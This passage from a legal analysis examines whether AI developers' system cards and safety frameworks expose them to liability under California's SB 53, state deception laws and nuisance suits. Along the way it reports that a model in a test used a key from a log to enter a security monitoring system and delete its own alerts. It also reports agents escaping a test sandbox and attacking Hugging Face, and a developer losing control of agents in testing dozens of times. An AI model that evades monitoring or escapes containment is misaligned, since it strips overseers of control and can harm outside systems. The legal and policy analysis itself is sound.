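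The critics' reading fits the framework's text better, though OpenAI's has some basis. The safeguards column is headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", which suggests that each safeguard addresses a risk in the neighbouring column. But the word "require" comes with no condition about autonomy. Another table in the framework already calls for a misalignment safeguards report when a model combines long-range autonomy with High capability in any tracked category, so the cybersecurity entry would add little on OpenAI's reading.

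An early outside review of the framework helps both sides slightly. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, ailabwatch welcomed the framework's prominent treatment of misalignment during internal deployment, but complained that its safeguards sections were too vague to make it "much of a commitment".

### What the card proves on each reading

If the critics are right about the wording, the card comes close to proving a breach. In it, OpenAI says that the model was High and was deployed internally. It also concedes that its monitoring of internal use was asynchronous, reviewing activity afterwards instead of blocking it, and so would not be "adequate for a Safeguards Report for internal deployment risks". But the card doesn't say how many staff used the model, so it doesn't establish that the deployment was "large-scale". OpenAI might also have had safeguards other than monitoring.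 Usage logs and internal safeguards reports should settle both points.

On OpenAI's reading, the question is whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy, which cannot be determined from the card. OpenAI wrote that it had no evidence of such autonomy, but also that it lacked robust tests for it and "had to lean on proxy evaluations". A spokesperson told Nolan that internal experts had confirmed the proxy results.

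The other results in the card are mixed. The model completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, and OpenAI wrote that its performance suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw it produce new findings after tens of hours of analysis. In one exercise it found a key in a log, used it to enter the security monitoring system, and deleted the alerts it had set off. The exercise was about evading defences, so this shows skill more than a tendency to disobey. But the model solved none of the multi-stage scenarios that Irregular, an outside security lab, used to test its planning. The framework's definition of long-range autonomy is also demanding, since it includes deceiving people where an attack requires it.

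The Midas Project argues that OpenAI cannot prove the model lacked this autonomy, especially since an earlier, weaker model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks unaided. That is a fair criticism of a safety decision, but in an enforcement suit the attorney general would normally have to prove the breach. Under OpenAI's reading of the rule, the lack of tests would therefore help OpenAI.

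A charge that the card was misleading would be weaker than a charge that OpenAI broke its framework. Gallagher points out that OpenAI says in the introduction that it is "activating the associated safeguards", and discloses the gap only much later in the card. But OpenAI disclosed both the gap and its own interpretation there on the day of release, so it would be hard to show that it concealed them, as with the GPT-5 scores in *Raine*.

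SB 53 also requires a large developer that materially modifies its framework to publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days. OpenAI called the note a clarification of what it had always meant. If a court decided that the note was a material change to the framework, a paragraph near the end of a system card would probably not satisfy that duty.

An enforcer would also have to show that the Preparedness Framework is the document SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow. Version 2 dates from April 2025, before SB 53 became law. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, a much higher threshold than the statute's. But OpenAI's reported reply disputed what the framework meant without disputing that it applied.

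### Other cards and other frameworks

A numerical threshold makes the comparison easier. In August 2025 xAI published a framework that, as Gallagher describes it, barred the company from deploying a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI answered that the threshold did not apply to a coding model. SB 53 was not yet in force, but such a case under the law would depend mainly on whether the framework contained that exception.

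Google's case depends on when a model is new enough to need fresh tests. On 12 February 2026, Google released an update to Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied, then added that it had done further safety tests. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own card. Gallagher suspects that the Deep Think update was already running on 3.1 Pro. If so, Google may have had to publish a transparency report a week earlier, but only its records could show which model was running.

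Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic limited its legal exposure by publishing a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. The Midas Project considers this framework much thinner than the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which remained voluntary. Breaking the voluntary policy would not by itself lead to a penalty for failing to follow a statutory framework. But the law's ban on misleading statements covers anything Anthropic says about how it manages catastrophic risk, so it could still be a violation to claim falsely in a system card that the company had followed the voluntary policy.

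### The attorney general's response

In February the attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. There is no reported enforcement action over the GPT-5.3-Codex card or penalty under SB 53 over another card.

The same safeguard came up again after agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Some experts then questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented its protections against misalignment in large-scale internal deployment, according to Fortune (2026). The attack involved later models, so it doesn't prove that OpenAI misjudged GPT-5.3-Codex, but it does make the February dispute look more serious than a disagreement about table columns. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen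 SB 53 after the hack*).

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company misled the public about its safeguards and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". The title page cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance statute, not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law likely appealed to the state partly because it covers misleading statements about any subject, which is also why it features in other state deception suits.

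The complaint also alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report the rest. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, but three of the four definitions require death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the behaviour shows materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour. OpenAI's agents broke out during a cybersecurity test, so the parties could dispute what that test was designed to elicit.

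### Negligence per se

An injured person cannot collect SB 53's penalties, but may try to use a violation to help prove negligence. Under the doctrine of negligence per se, breaking a safety law can stand in for proof of carelessness. Section 669 of California's Evidence Code presumes that a defendant failed to take due care if four things are true:

- the defendant violated a statute, ordinance or regulation;
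- the violation caused the injury;
- the injury came from the kind of event the law was designed to prevent; and
- the injured person belongs to the class the law was meant to protect.

The defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that it did what a prudent person who wanted to obey the law would have done. OpenAI could cite its reading of the framework to show this. In *Quiroz v. Seventh Avenue Center* (2006), a California appeal court stressed that the doctrine is a rule of evidence and not a separate claim, so the plaintiff must still bring an ordinary negligence claim.

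The third condition rules out most of the cases against chatbots so far. The legislature wrote SB 53 to prevent mass-casualty weapons, autonomous cyberattacks and loss of control, not harms like one person's suicide after months of conversation. The timing is wrong too. Tech Justice Law's complaint for Michael Lines includes a count headed "Negligence (Cal. Business Code)", but that count cannot rest on SB 53 because he was injured nine months before the law's duties began.

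A harder case would arise if a developer skipped a containment measure that its framework required, and its agents then broke into a hospital's network and caused one patient's death. The developer would argue that the legislature deliberately set the threshold at more than 50 people. The family would answer that an autonomous cyberattack is the kind of event the law addresses, and that the threshold describes the size of the risk, not the number of people who must die before anybody can rely on the statute. The family's argument seems at least respectable, but no court has tested it in a reported decision.

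Whether a violation caused an injury depends on which duty the developer broke. Ignoring a required safeguard could cause an injury directly, but leaving a test summary out of a system card rarely would, unless somebody would have acted differently after reading it. A plaintiff should therefore use the card mainly as evidence that the developer did not follow its framework, and plead that failure as the violation.

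Even if the presumption fails, the plaintiff can offer the framework as ordinary evidence of care, because *Dillenbeck* lets California juries consider a company's own safety rules. Section 5(c) of SB 53 provides that the law's duties are cumulative and do not relieve anyone of duties under other laws, so a company that published a perfect transparency report could still lose a negligence case over the same model.

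### Borrowing the statute through the Unfair Competition Law

California's Unfair Competition Law bans any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice. Because the ban covers "unlawful" practices, a plaintiff can use it to sue over a violation of another statute, as the California Supreme Court explained in *Cel-Tech Communications v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999). The other statute need not give private people a right to sue. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), the same court let customers use the Unfair Competition Law to sue over alleged violations of a federal banking law, even though Congress had repealed that law's private right of action.

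OpenAI would reply that the legislature reserved enforcement of SB 53 for the attorney general. The text gives that argument limited support, because it reserves only actions to recover "a civil penalty described in this section", and a private plaintiff would seek a different remedy. Section 5(c) also preserves rights and remedies under existing law, which includes the Unfair Competition Law. The court in *Rose* relied partly on a similar clause in the banking statute. A court could still find that private suits would interfere with the statutory scheme, but the plaintiff has the stronger case on the wording.

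The larger obstacle is what a private plaintiff can get. They must have lost money or property because of the violation, and can recover only restitution and an injunction, not damages for a death or injury. A subscriber might seek a refund by arguing that they paid for a model because of a false safety claim, but few subscribers read system cards. Public prosecutors do not need to have lost anything and can seek up to $2,500 per violation. (Nonprofits have brought their own suit under this law against Anthropic and other developers.)

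### New York and federal pre-emption

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, began as a stricter bill than California's SB 53. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it much closer to SB 53.

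| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Main duties | Publish and follow a framework; publish a report on each new model | Much the same |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 72 hours in most cases |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
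| Who can sue for penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Dedicated oversight office | No | Yes, in the Department of Financial Services |

The New York office may turn out to be the most important difference, because disputes like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex need someone with the time and expertise to compare the documents. But neither state requires an independent body to check a system card before release.

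Federal law could override both statutes, and SB 53 provides that it does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order alone cannot override a state law. That requires a valid federal statute or regulation, or a court ruling that the state law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. On 20 March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress pre-empt state AI laws, but it proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks to replace them, as Gallagher notes.

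By October, developers were beginning to adopt a self-regulatory safety framework from the president, and the Federal Trade Commission was reportedly stepping up its own inquiry into OpenAI and others (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). A voluntary framework does not displace state law. As of early December 2026, no reported federal statute or court decision blocks SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

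If Congress acts, the effect on lawsuits will depend on the statute's wording. A statute that pre-empted only state rules on frontier models could end SB 53's penalties without affecting negligence and product liability claims. A broader one might bar some of those claims too. Developers might then publish less, but a plaintiff with a surviving claim could still use the cards they had already published, because the rule on party admissions applies whether or not the law required the company to publish them.

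## State attorneys general: published safety claims as deception

A developer could lie about how its chatbot treats suicidal teenagers without breaking SB 53, but state consumer protection laws cover misleading statements about almost anything a company offers to the public. Ten states used such laws against OpenAI in 2026: Florida on 1 June, eight others on 14 October and California in November.

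### Florida's complaint

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in a state court in Highlands County. The filing opens with a screenshot of OpenAI's phrase "Built with safety in mind", followed by the state's first words, "Not so", according to Creative Loafing Tampa Bay's *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit*.

Four of the ten counts in Florida's *Complaint* come under the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. They allege unfair practices, unconscionable practices, deceptive practices, and the collection of data from children under 13 without parental consent. The other six are negligence, gross negligence, design defect, failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. Altman is a defendant on every count except fraudulent misrepresentation.

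Most of the statements Florida challenges come from advertising. OpenAI wrote on LinkedIn that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default", and it says on its website that safety is "core to our mission". Its advertisements showed people using ChatGPT to run a 2,000-acre farm, fix cars and manage their health, and Florida alleges that OpenAI did not disclose in any of them that ChatGPT makes mistakes. Florida also alleges that OpenAI falsely claims ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing, the allegation closest to the subject of a system card.

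The state offers two kinds of evidence against these statements. One kind concerns OpenAI's internal conduct, such as the shortened review of GPT-4o and Altman allegedly telling the board in December 2022 that a safety panel had approved GPT-4 features it had not approved. Jan Leike, who led a safety team, wrote when he left that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Much of this evidence comes from press reports, especially an April 2026 *New Yorker* article, so the state will need the people involved to testify.

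The rest is outside research and individual tragedies, including Adam Raine's death and a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The research varies in how directly it concerns ChatGPT. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, had researchers pose as teenagers and got ChatGPT to write suicide notes for an invented 13-year-old, which bears directly on the claim about keeping teenagers safe. But another study tested several AI assistants together and found errors in about 45% of their answers about the news, and the lawyers never identify the chatbot that encouraged a supposedly hallucinating girl to go into the woods.

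Florida wants damages, an injunction against further misrepresentation, limits on collecting children's data, and civil penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. "Wilful" includes conduct the company should have known was deceptive. The total penalty depends heavily on what counts as one violation. The state says ChatGPT has millions of users in Florida, and counting one violation for each of a million users would allow penalties of up to $10 billion. Counting one for each advertisement might allow less than $1 million.

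OpenAI replied that ChatGPT is a general-purpose tool that hundreds of millions of people use for legitimate purposes. It said its models had repeatedly encouraged the suspects in two shootings to seek real-world support, and that it had cooperated with the police (Action News Jax). On 28 September Florida asked for a temporary injunction, a court order that would apply while the case continues. Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026) lists the request as undecided.

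### The sentence in paragraph 161

In their complaint, Florida's lawyers quote OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) as evidence of what the company knew. They write in paragraph 161 that OpenAI has known since at least 2023 that "As with prior GPT models", GPT-4 may respond to unsafe requests with "advice on committing crimes". OpenAI attached the GPT-4 system card to the report, but the lawyers do not cite any system card in the complaint.

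The lawyers joined two sentences with an ellipsis. In the original, "As with prior GPT models" introduces an explanation of how OpenAI trained GPT-4 on human feedback, and the remark about crimes comes three sentences later. The splice does not badly distort OpenAI's view, because elsewhere in the same section it wrote that GPT-4 "poses similar risks as smaller language models", including harmful advice. But OpenAI could easily use the splice to question how carefully the state has read its documents.

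If Florida shows a jury that sentence, OpenAI will want the jury to see the following paragraphs too. OpenAI described extra safety training there and reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for forbidden content. It also conceded that jailbreaks still worked.

The sentence is fairly good evidence that OpenAI knew in March 2023 that its models could give criminals advice. It is weaker evidence of deception, because OpenAI published it. The report's section on limitations could have helped Florida more. There, OpenAI urged "great care" in high-stakes contexts and suggested that some users might need to avoid high-stakes uses altogether. A jury could compare that advice with the later advertisements about health. OpenAI would answer that the advertisements concerned newer, more reliable models, and it might cite the accuracy scores in its later system cards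 as evidence.

### The eight suits of October

The attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI separately in their own state courts. They share lawyers, and Bernard and Hendrix found long identical passages in the complaints. All except Arizona's are Republicans, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

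The states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling people, especially parents, that ChatGPT was safe when it was harmful. West Virginia, for example, accuses the company of misleading the public into believing that ChatGPT puts safety first (Schulz (2026), in *AG McCuskey Sues Makers Of ChatGPT For Violating Consumer Protection Laws*). The states also object to the 12+ or 13+ age rating that OpenAI claimed for its app. As evidence, they cite whistleblowers, hurried testing and OpenAI's admissions about the Hugging Face attack. Iowa has a separate count about the testing of autonomous agents. News coverage does not establish whether any of the eight complaints quotes a system card.

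The states seek penalties, damages and court orders to change how ChatGPT works. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that some also want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless the developer can show that the models are aligned with human values. That would be an unusually broad remedy for misleading advertising, and a judge may doubt that a consumer protection statute authorises it.

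OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack, and that no system can be perfect. In August it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger safeguards and parental controls. The reply includes a comparative safety claim, which a state could ask OpenAI to substantiate. No court is reported to have ruled on whether any of the nine complaints, including Florida's, states a valid claim.

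California's November suit concerns a narrower set of statements. The California Department of Justice alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, in sandboxes strong enough to contain them. The department says OpenAI didn't know its agents had attacked Hugging Face until Hugging Face told the company days later. If California proves both the assurance and the delay, it will have shown a more specific contradiction than most of those in Florida's complaint.

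### What makes a safety claim deceptive

Most state consumer protection laws resemble the federal one, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, deception requires a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances and that is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or how they use it. The FTC presumes that express claims and claims about health or safety are material.

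Florida's courts use a similar definition but add that the deception must be "to the consumer's detriment". The state's statute requires them to give great weight to the FTC's interpretations. A company can violate the law without meaning to deceive, although intent or carelessness may affect the penalty.

In some states, the attorney general does not have to prove that anyone relied on the false statement. Iowa lets its attorney general seek an injunction or reimbursement without proving reliance, damages or intent to deceive. Arizona bans deceptive sales practices "whether or not any person has in fact been misled". A Florida appeal court held in *Davis v. Powertel* (2000) that even private plaintiffs do not have to prove they relied on the deceptive practice. California requires private plaintiffs, but not the attorney general, to prove reliance under its Unfair Competition Law.

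Florida's lawyers plead reliance only for fraud, where the common law requires it. They allege in paragraph 295 that consumers relied on OpenAI's safety claims when deciding whether to use ChatGPT, but they don't name any who did. They also plead that OpenAI "has known, or should have known" that ChatGPT was unsafe for teenagers. "Should have known" describes negligence, and Florida's courts normally require a fraud defendant to have known that the statement was false. The deception count is much easier to prove than the fraud count, although both concern nearly the same statements.

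### Puffery and measurable claims

Puffery is praise so vague that no reasonable buyer would treat it as fact. In *Southland Sod Farms v. Stover Seed* (1997), a dispute over advertisements for lawn grass, a federal appeals court treated "Less is More" as puffery but "50% Less Mowing" as a claim the seller could have to prove.

Safety slogans are harder to classify because context can give them a factual meaning. In *L.A. Taxi Cooperative v. Uber* (2015), taxi companies sued Uber over advertisements that promised the "safest rides on the road". A federal judge refused to dismiss the claim because Uber had surrounded such phrases with details of its background checks and comparisons with taxis. A reasonable reader could conclude that an Uber ride was measurably safer.

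The statements in Florida's complaint range from slogans to numbers. No court has ruled on them, so the middle column is a prediction.

| Statement | Likely treatment | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety is "core to our mission" | Puffery, unless the context makes it specific | Budgets and release decisions, at best |
| GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" | Mostly puffery | A comparison with experts' answers |
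| ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default" | Partly factual | Which protections start automatically for teenagers, and how often they fail |
| ChatGPT agent "notably surpasses human performance" on certain data science tasks | Factual | The test and its human baseline |
| A safety team would receive 20% of OpenAI's computing power | A factual promise | Records of computer use |

Florida's allegation that the team received only 1% to 2% of computing power may not be enough to disprove OpenAI's promise, although this promise looks like the easiest to disprove. In July 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date", spread over four years. If the company's total then grew tenfold, a fifth of the old amount would be 2% of the new one. The state would need to compare what the team received with the amount promised, and account for the fact that OpenAI dissolved the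 team in May 2024, less than a year into the four-year period.

System cards contain far more measurable claims than advertisements do, so they are easier to prove false. But developers usually print a test's conditions beside its score, which makes the cards less likely to mislead. An allegation of deception by half-truth is more likely to succeed when marketing material repeats the score without the conditions.

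### Whether consumers see a system card

Florida probably built its deception count on LinkedIn posts and television-style advertisements because few ChatGPT users read system cards. The state does not have to find a user who relied on a card, but it would still have to explain how a technical document could mislead ordinary consumers who never saw it, or why its contents would matter to their choice.

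The law judges a statement by its intended audience. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), California's attorney general proved that the company had marketed pelvic mesh implants deceptively, partly through instructions for use written for surgeons. The company argued that doctors already knew the risks, but an appeals court agreed that the materials were likely to deceive them and upheld about $302 million in penalties. A system card could similarly mislead a hospital or school that studied it before buying access to a model. Journalists also repeat cards' headline scores to people who don't read the cards themselves.

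A developer might respond that a system card is scientific writing rather than advertising, so free-speech law protects it more strongly. In *ONY v. Cornerstone Therapeutics* (2013), a federal appeals court in New York rejected a false advertising claim over a journal article that compared drugs for premature babies. The court treated conclusions on a disputed scientific question as closer to opinion than to fact, at least where the article disclosed its data and methods. A thorough system card shares some of these features, but no independent journal has reviewed it, and the developer that wrote it sells the product.

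California's Supreme Court took a less protective view of corporate statements in *Kasky v. Nike* (2002). Nike had answered criticism of its suppliers' factories in press releases and letters to newspapers and universities. The court held that these were commercial speech because Nike was making factual claims about its own operations to potential customers. By that reasoning, a system card's account of how OpenAI tested its product would also be commercial speech in California, which the state may regulate if it is misleading.

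OpenAI would have trouble using a candid system card to excuse a misleading advertisement. In *Williams v. Gerber Products* (2008), the front of a children's snack package showed fruit that the product did not contain. A federal appeals court held that reasonable parents need not check the ingredients list on the side to correct that impression. Someone who sees an advertisement would have to look much further to find a system card. The short label in ChatGPT warning users that it can make mistakes is more useful to OpenAI, and it makes Florida's allegation that the defendants "take no effort" to alert the public look overstated.

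### Pieces Technologies and an advertised error rate

Texas has settled a case about a published AI test score. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold software that summarised patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff. At least four large Texas hospitals had given the company patient data. Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 0.001%, or fewer than one in 100,000. Attorney General Ken Paxton investigated under the state's deceptive trade practices law, and his office alleged that the company's figures were likely inaccurate and might have deceived hospitals.

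In September 2024 the company signed an agreement called an assurance of voluntary compliance. It paid no penalty, denied wrongdoing and maintained that it had stated its error rate accurately. No court decided who was right. For five years, the company must:

- define any accuracy measure it advertises and explain how it calculated the result, or have an independent auditor substantiate the claim;
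- avoid false or unsubstantiated statements about its products' accuracy, testing and monitoring; and
- tell customers about known or reasonably knowable harmful uses, and provide documentation on matters such as training data, intended purpose and limitations.

The final requirement is close to an order to publish a model card.

A company that advertises a severe error rate as low as one in 100,000 needs a very large test to support it. Suppose reviewers check *n* independent summaries and find no severe errors. If the true rate were one in 100,000, the chance of that result would be (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ, which falls to 5% only when *n* reaches about 300,000. By the same 5% threshold, finding no severe errors in 10,000 summaries would be consistent with a rate as high as one in 3,300. The company would also have to define "severe", because a narrow definition can lower the rate without any change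 in the software.

The agreement binds only Pieces Technologies, but another attorney general could use the same terms. OpenAI's system cards would meet part of the first requirement, since they usually name the measure and describe the test. An outsider might still struggle to check the result, given that Reed and colleagues found gaps, such as missing sample questions, in reports on weapons tests.

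### Meta's enforcement reports

The states have taken the half-truth theory furthest against Meta. In October 2023, 33 states sued the company together in federal court in California, and others sued in their own courts. They alleged, among other things, that Meta had used its quarterly Community Standards Enforcement Reports to make Instagram look safer than it was. The reports resemble system cards in that Meta wrote them about its own product and chose the measures.

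The central figure was prevalence, the share of views that went to content that broke Meta's rules. The states compared it with an internal survey that asked Instagram users about their experiences over the previous seven days.

| Subject | Published share of Instagram views, third quarter of 2021 | Users who reported seeing it within seven days, 2021 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-injury | Less than 0.05% | 6.7% |
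| Bullying and harassment | 0.05% to 0.06% | 28.3% |

Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director then working there as a consultant, sent survey results to senior executives on 5 October 2021. In the survey, 8.4% of users aged 13 to 15 said they had seen self-harm content. Meta published the enforcement report about five weeks later without the survey results.

The two sets of figures look contradictory, but both can be true. If a share *p* of views is harmful, the chance that somebody meets at least one harmful item in *n* independent views is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 0.05%, the result is:

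| Views | Chance of at least one harmful item |
|---|---|
| 100 | 5% |
| 500 | 22% |
| 1,500 | 53% |
| 5,000 | 92% |

A person who views about 215 posts a day reaches 1,500 in a week. The calculation can also start from the share of users exposed. At a prevalence of 0.05%, about 140 independent views per user would expose 6.7% of users to self-harm content, and at 0.055%, about 600 would expose 28.3% to bullying. Users could plausibly view that many posts in a week on Instagram, so the survey does not prove that Meta's published percentages were wrong.

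Real views are not independent, because a recommendation system shows people more of what they have already watched. Suppose all the harmful views went to 2% of users. Harmful content would make up 2.5% of what those users saw, or about 37 items in every 1,500, and the other 98% would see none. The average would still be 0.05%. A parent who read only that average could not tell whether all users saw harmful content rarely or a few children saw it often.

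The survey and the report also measured different things. Users decided for themselves what counted as bullying, and some of what upset them would not have broken Meta's rules. They may also misremember what they saw and when. These are reasonable grounds for Meta to distinguish the figures, but the states could make their case even if Meta had calculated prevalence correctly. They had to prove that reasonable people would take a tiny prevalence to mean that few users saw harmful content, and that Meta left them with that impression by omitting the survey.

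The US Supreme Court distinguished pure omissions from half-truths in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), a case about statements to investors. In the Court's example, a child who eats a whole cake and says nothing has made a pure omission, but if he tells his parents only that he had dessert, he has told a half-truth. Investors cannot sue over pure omissions under the rule in that case, but many consumer protection laws, including Florida's, also cover omissions. The distinction still matters for system cards because leaving out a result could turn a reassuring published score into a half-truth.

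OpenAI avoided this problem in the GPT-5 card by printing both of GPT-4o's self-harm scores. In October 2025, it similarly published both the estimated share of weekly users who showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and the much smaller share of messages containing such signs, 0.01%. If it had published only the share of messages, it would have been open to the objection the states made to Meta's reports.

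Meta tried to get the states' cases dismissed, partly by relying on section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online platforms from liability for publishing what other people post. In October 2024 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed parts of the federal case on that ground but let much of it proceed, including deception claims. The same month, a Massachusetts judge refused to dismiss that state's suit, reasoning that it concerned Meta's own conduct and statements. Section 230 should be an even weaker defence for OpenAI, since the states are suing over what OpenAI said about ChatGPT and what ChatGPT wrote.

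New Mexico's case was the first to reach a jury. Its attorney general, Raúl Torrez, had sued in December 2023 after investigators posed as children on accounts they had set up. In March 2026 the jury found that Meta had violated the state's Unfair Practices Act and imposed $375 million in civil penalties, which is 75,000 violations at the maximum of $5,000 each. Meta said it would appeal. The jurors had also heard about sexual predators and Meta's design choices, so we cannot tell from the total how much the published statistics contributed. By October 2026 the states had won $942 million from Meta with this approach, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*. That figure is too small to include the multistate settlement.

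The Kansas Attorney General (2026) announced the settlement on 26 August and put it at $17.1 billion. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) gives $18 billion. Either figure would make it one of the largest consumer protection settlements the states have won. The settlement is not a finding that the enforcement reports were deceptive, since a company may settle because of the cost of a trial, the risk of a larger verdict or the evidence on other claims.

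Florida's complaint contains nothing comparable to Meta's internal survey. It contrasts OpenAI's advertisements with outside studies, press reports and individual users' stories, and OpenAI can dispute how well each represents ordinary use. A closer equivalent would be an internal count, made before OpenAI posted that ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default", of how many teenagers had received dangerous replies. If OpenAI's moderation system flagged Adam Raine's messages, as his parents' lawyers allege, some of the records needed for such a count probably exist. Florida can ask for them in discovery, along with any draft system card that included results the published version left out.

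## Irreplaceable Education Fund v. Anthropic and others: laboratory findings as proof of danger

The attorneys general accuse OpenAI of making its products sound safer than they are. Four nonprofits that sued on 12 November 2026 instead accept the developers' warnings as true and want a California judge to stop the companies from building anything more powerful. "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong," their lawyers write of the predicted catastrophes. The judge will have to decide how far a company's account of a danger can justify an order made before most of the harm has happened.

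### The claim and the order sought

The Alliance for Secure AI, the Heat Initiative, Public Citizen and the Irreplaceable Education Fund sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, two OpenAI entities and two SpaceX Super Intelligence companies in San Francisco Superior Court. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* relies on the California statute that lets plaintiffs sue over breaches of other laws. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices the plaintiffs' lawyers call unlawful: letting AI systems improve themselves, developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, and deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, hack other people's computers or can escape their developers' control.

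No California statute bans research on general intelligence, so the lawyers argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance. Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that the lawyers accuse the companies of endangering public health and interfering with the use of property such as computer systems.

According to Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, the nonprofits want the judge to prohibit the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than their best on the day of the suit, and from letting AI direct research into more capable AI. A limit based on "more capable" would be hard to enforce because a new model may write better code than the last one but give worse medical advice. The obvious measure, the scores in system cards, also changes from one card to the next.

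In the first eleven paragraphs, the lawyers quote the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceX and Meta, along with a Google DeepMind paper and Anthropic's share registration document. They cite no system cards there, although system cards contain some of the best evidence for their allegation in paragraph 6 that the companies know their systems "do not consistently act in accordance with their intentions".

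Meta declined to comment on the suit and the other companies did not immediately respond, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). There is no reported ruling or formal answer. OpenAI may defend itself as it did in responding to Florida, which wants outside oversight of the company's new models. It said that it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, and that rules should apply to the whole industry. A judge might ask why an order is needed if the company has already paused, but the company can end a voluntary pause whenever it chooses.

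### Standing and remote harm

A private plaintiff under California's Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property because of the practice it challenges. The nonprofits say they diverted resources from planned work to deal with the threats from each company's models. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California* (2023), a doctors' association had spent staff time responding to an insurer's policy. The California Supreme Court held that diverting resources in this way can meet the requirement if the organisation was defending a genuine existing mission and did not spend the resources on the lawsuit itself.

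The companies will probably reply that the Alliance for Secure AI exists to warn people about AI and therefore lost nothing by doing so. The Heat Initiative, which campaigns for children's safety online, may find it easier to name a project it dropped.

A greater difficulty is that the harm is remote. The Unfair Competition Law allows an order against somebody who "proposes to engage" in an unlawful practice, but nuisance law is stricter. In *Koll-Irvine Center Property Owners Association v. County of Orange* (1994), property owners beside an airport sued over jet fuel tanks that they feared might explode. A California appeal court held that fear of a future injury could not by itself support a private nuisance claim. It also held that the owners lacked the special injury that a private plaintiff needs to sue over a public nuisance. The nonprofits may hope to avoid the second rule by suing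 under a different statute, and the companies will argue that this is an attempt to evade it.

A better precedent for the nonprofits is *People v. ConAgra* (2017), in which an appeal court upheld much of a public nuisance judgment against companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes. The plaintiffs had to prove that the companies actually knew of the hazard, and a developer's published warnings would help prove such knowledge. But lead paint was already poisoning children, and an order to stop research would go much further than the remedy in that case, which was money to remove the paint.

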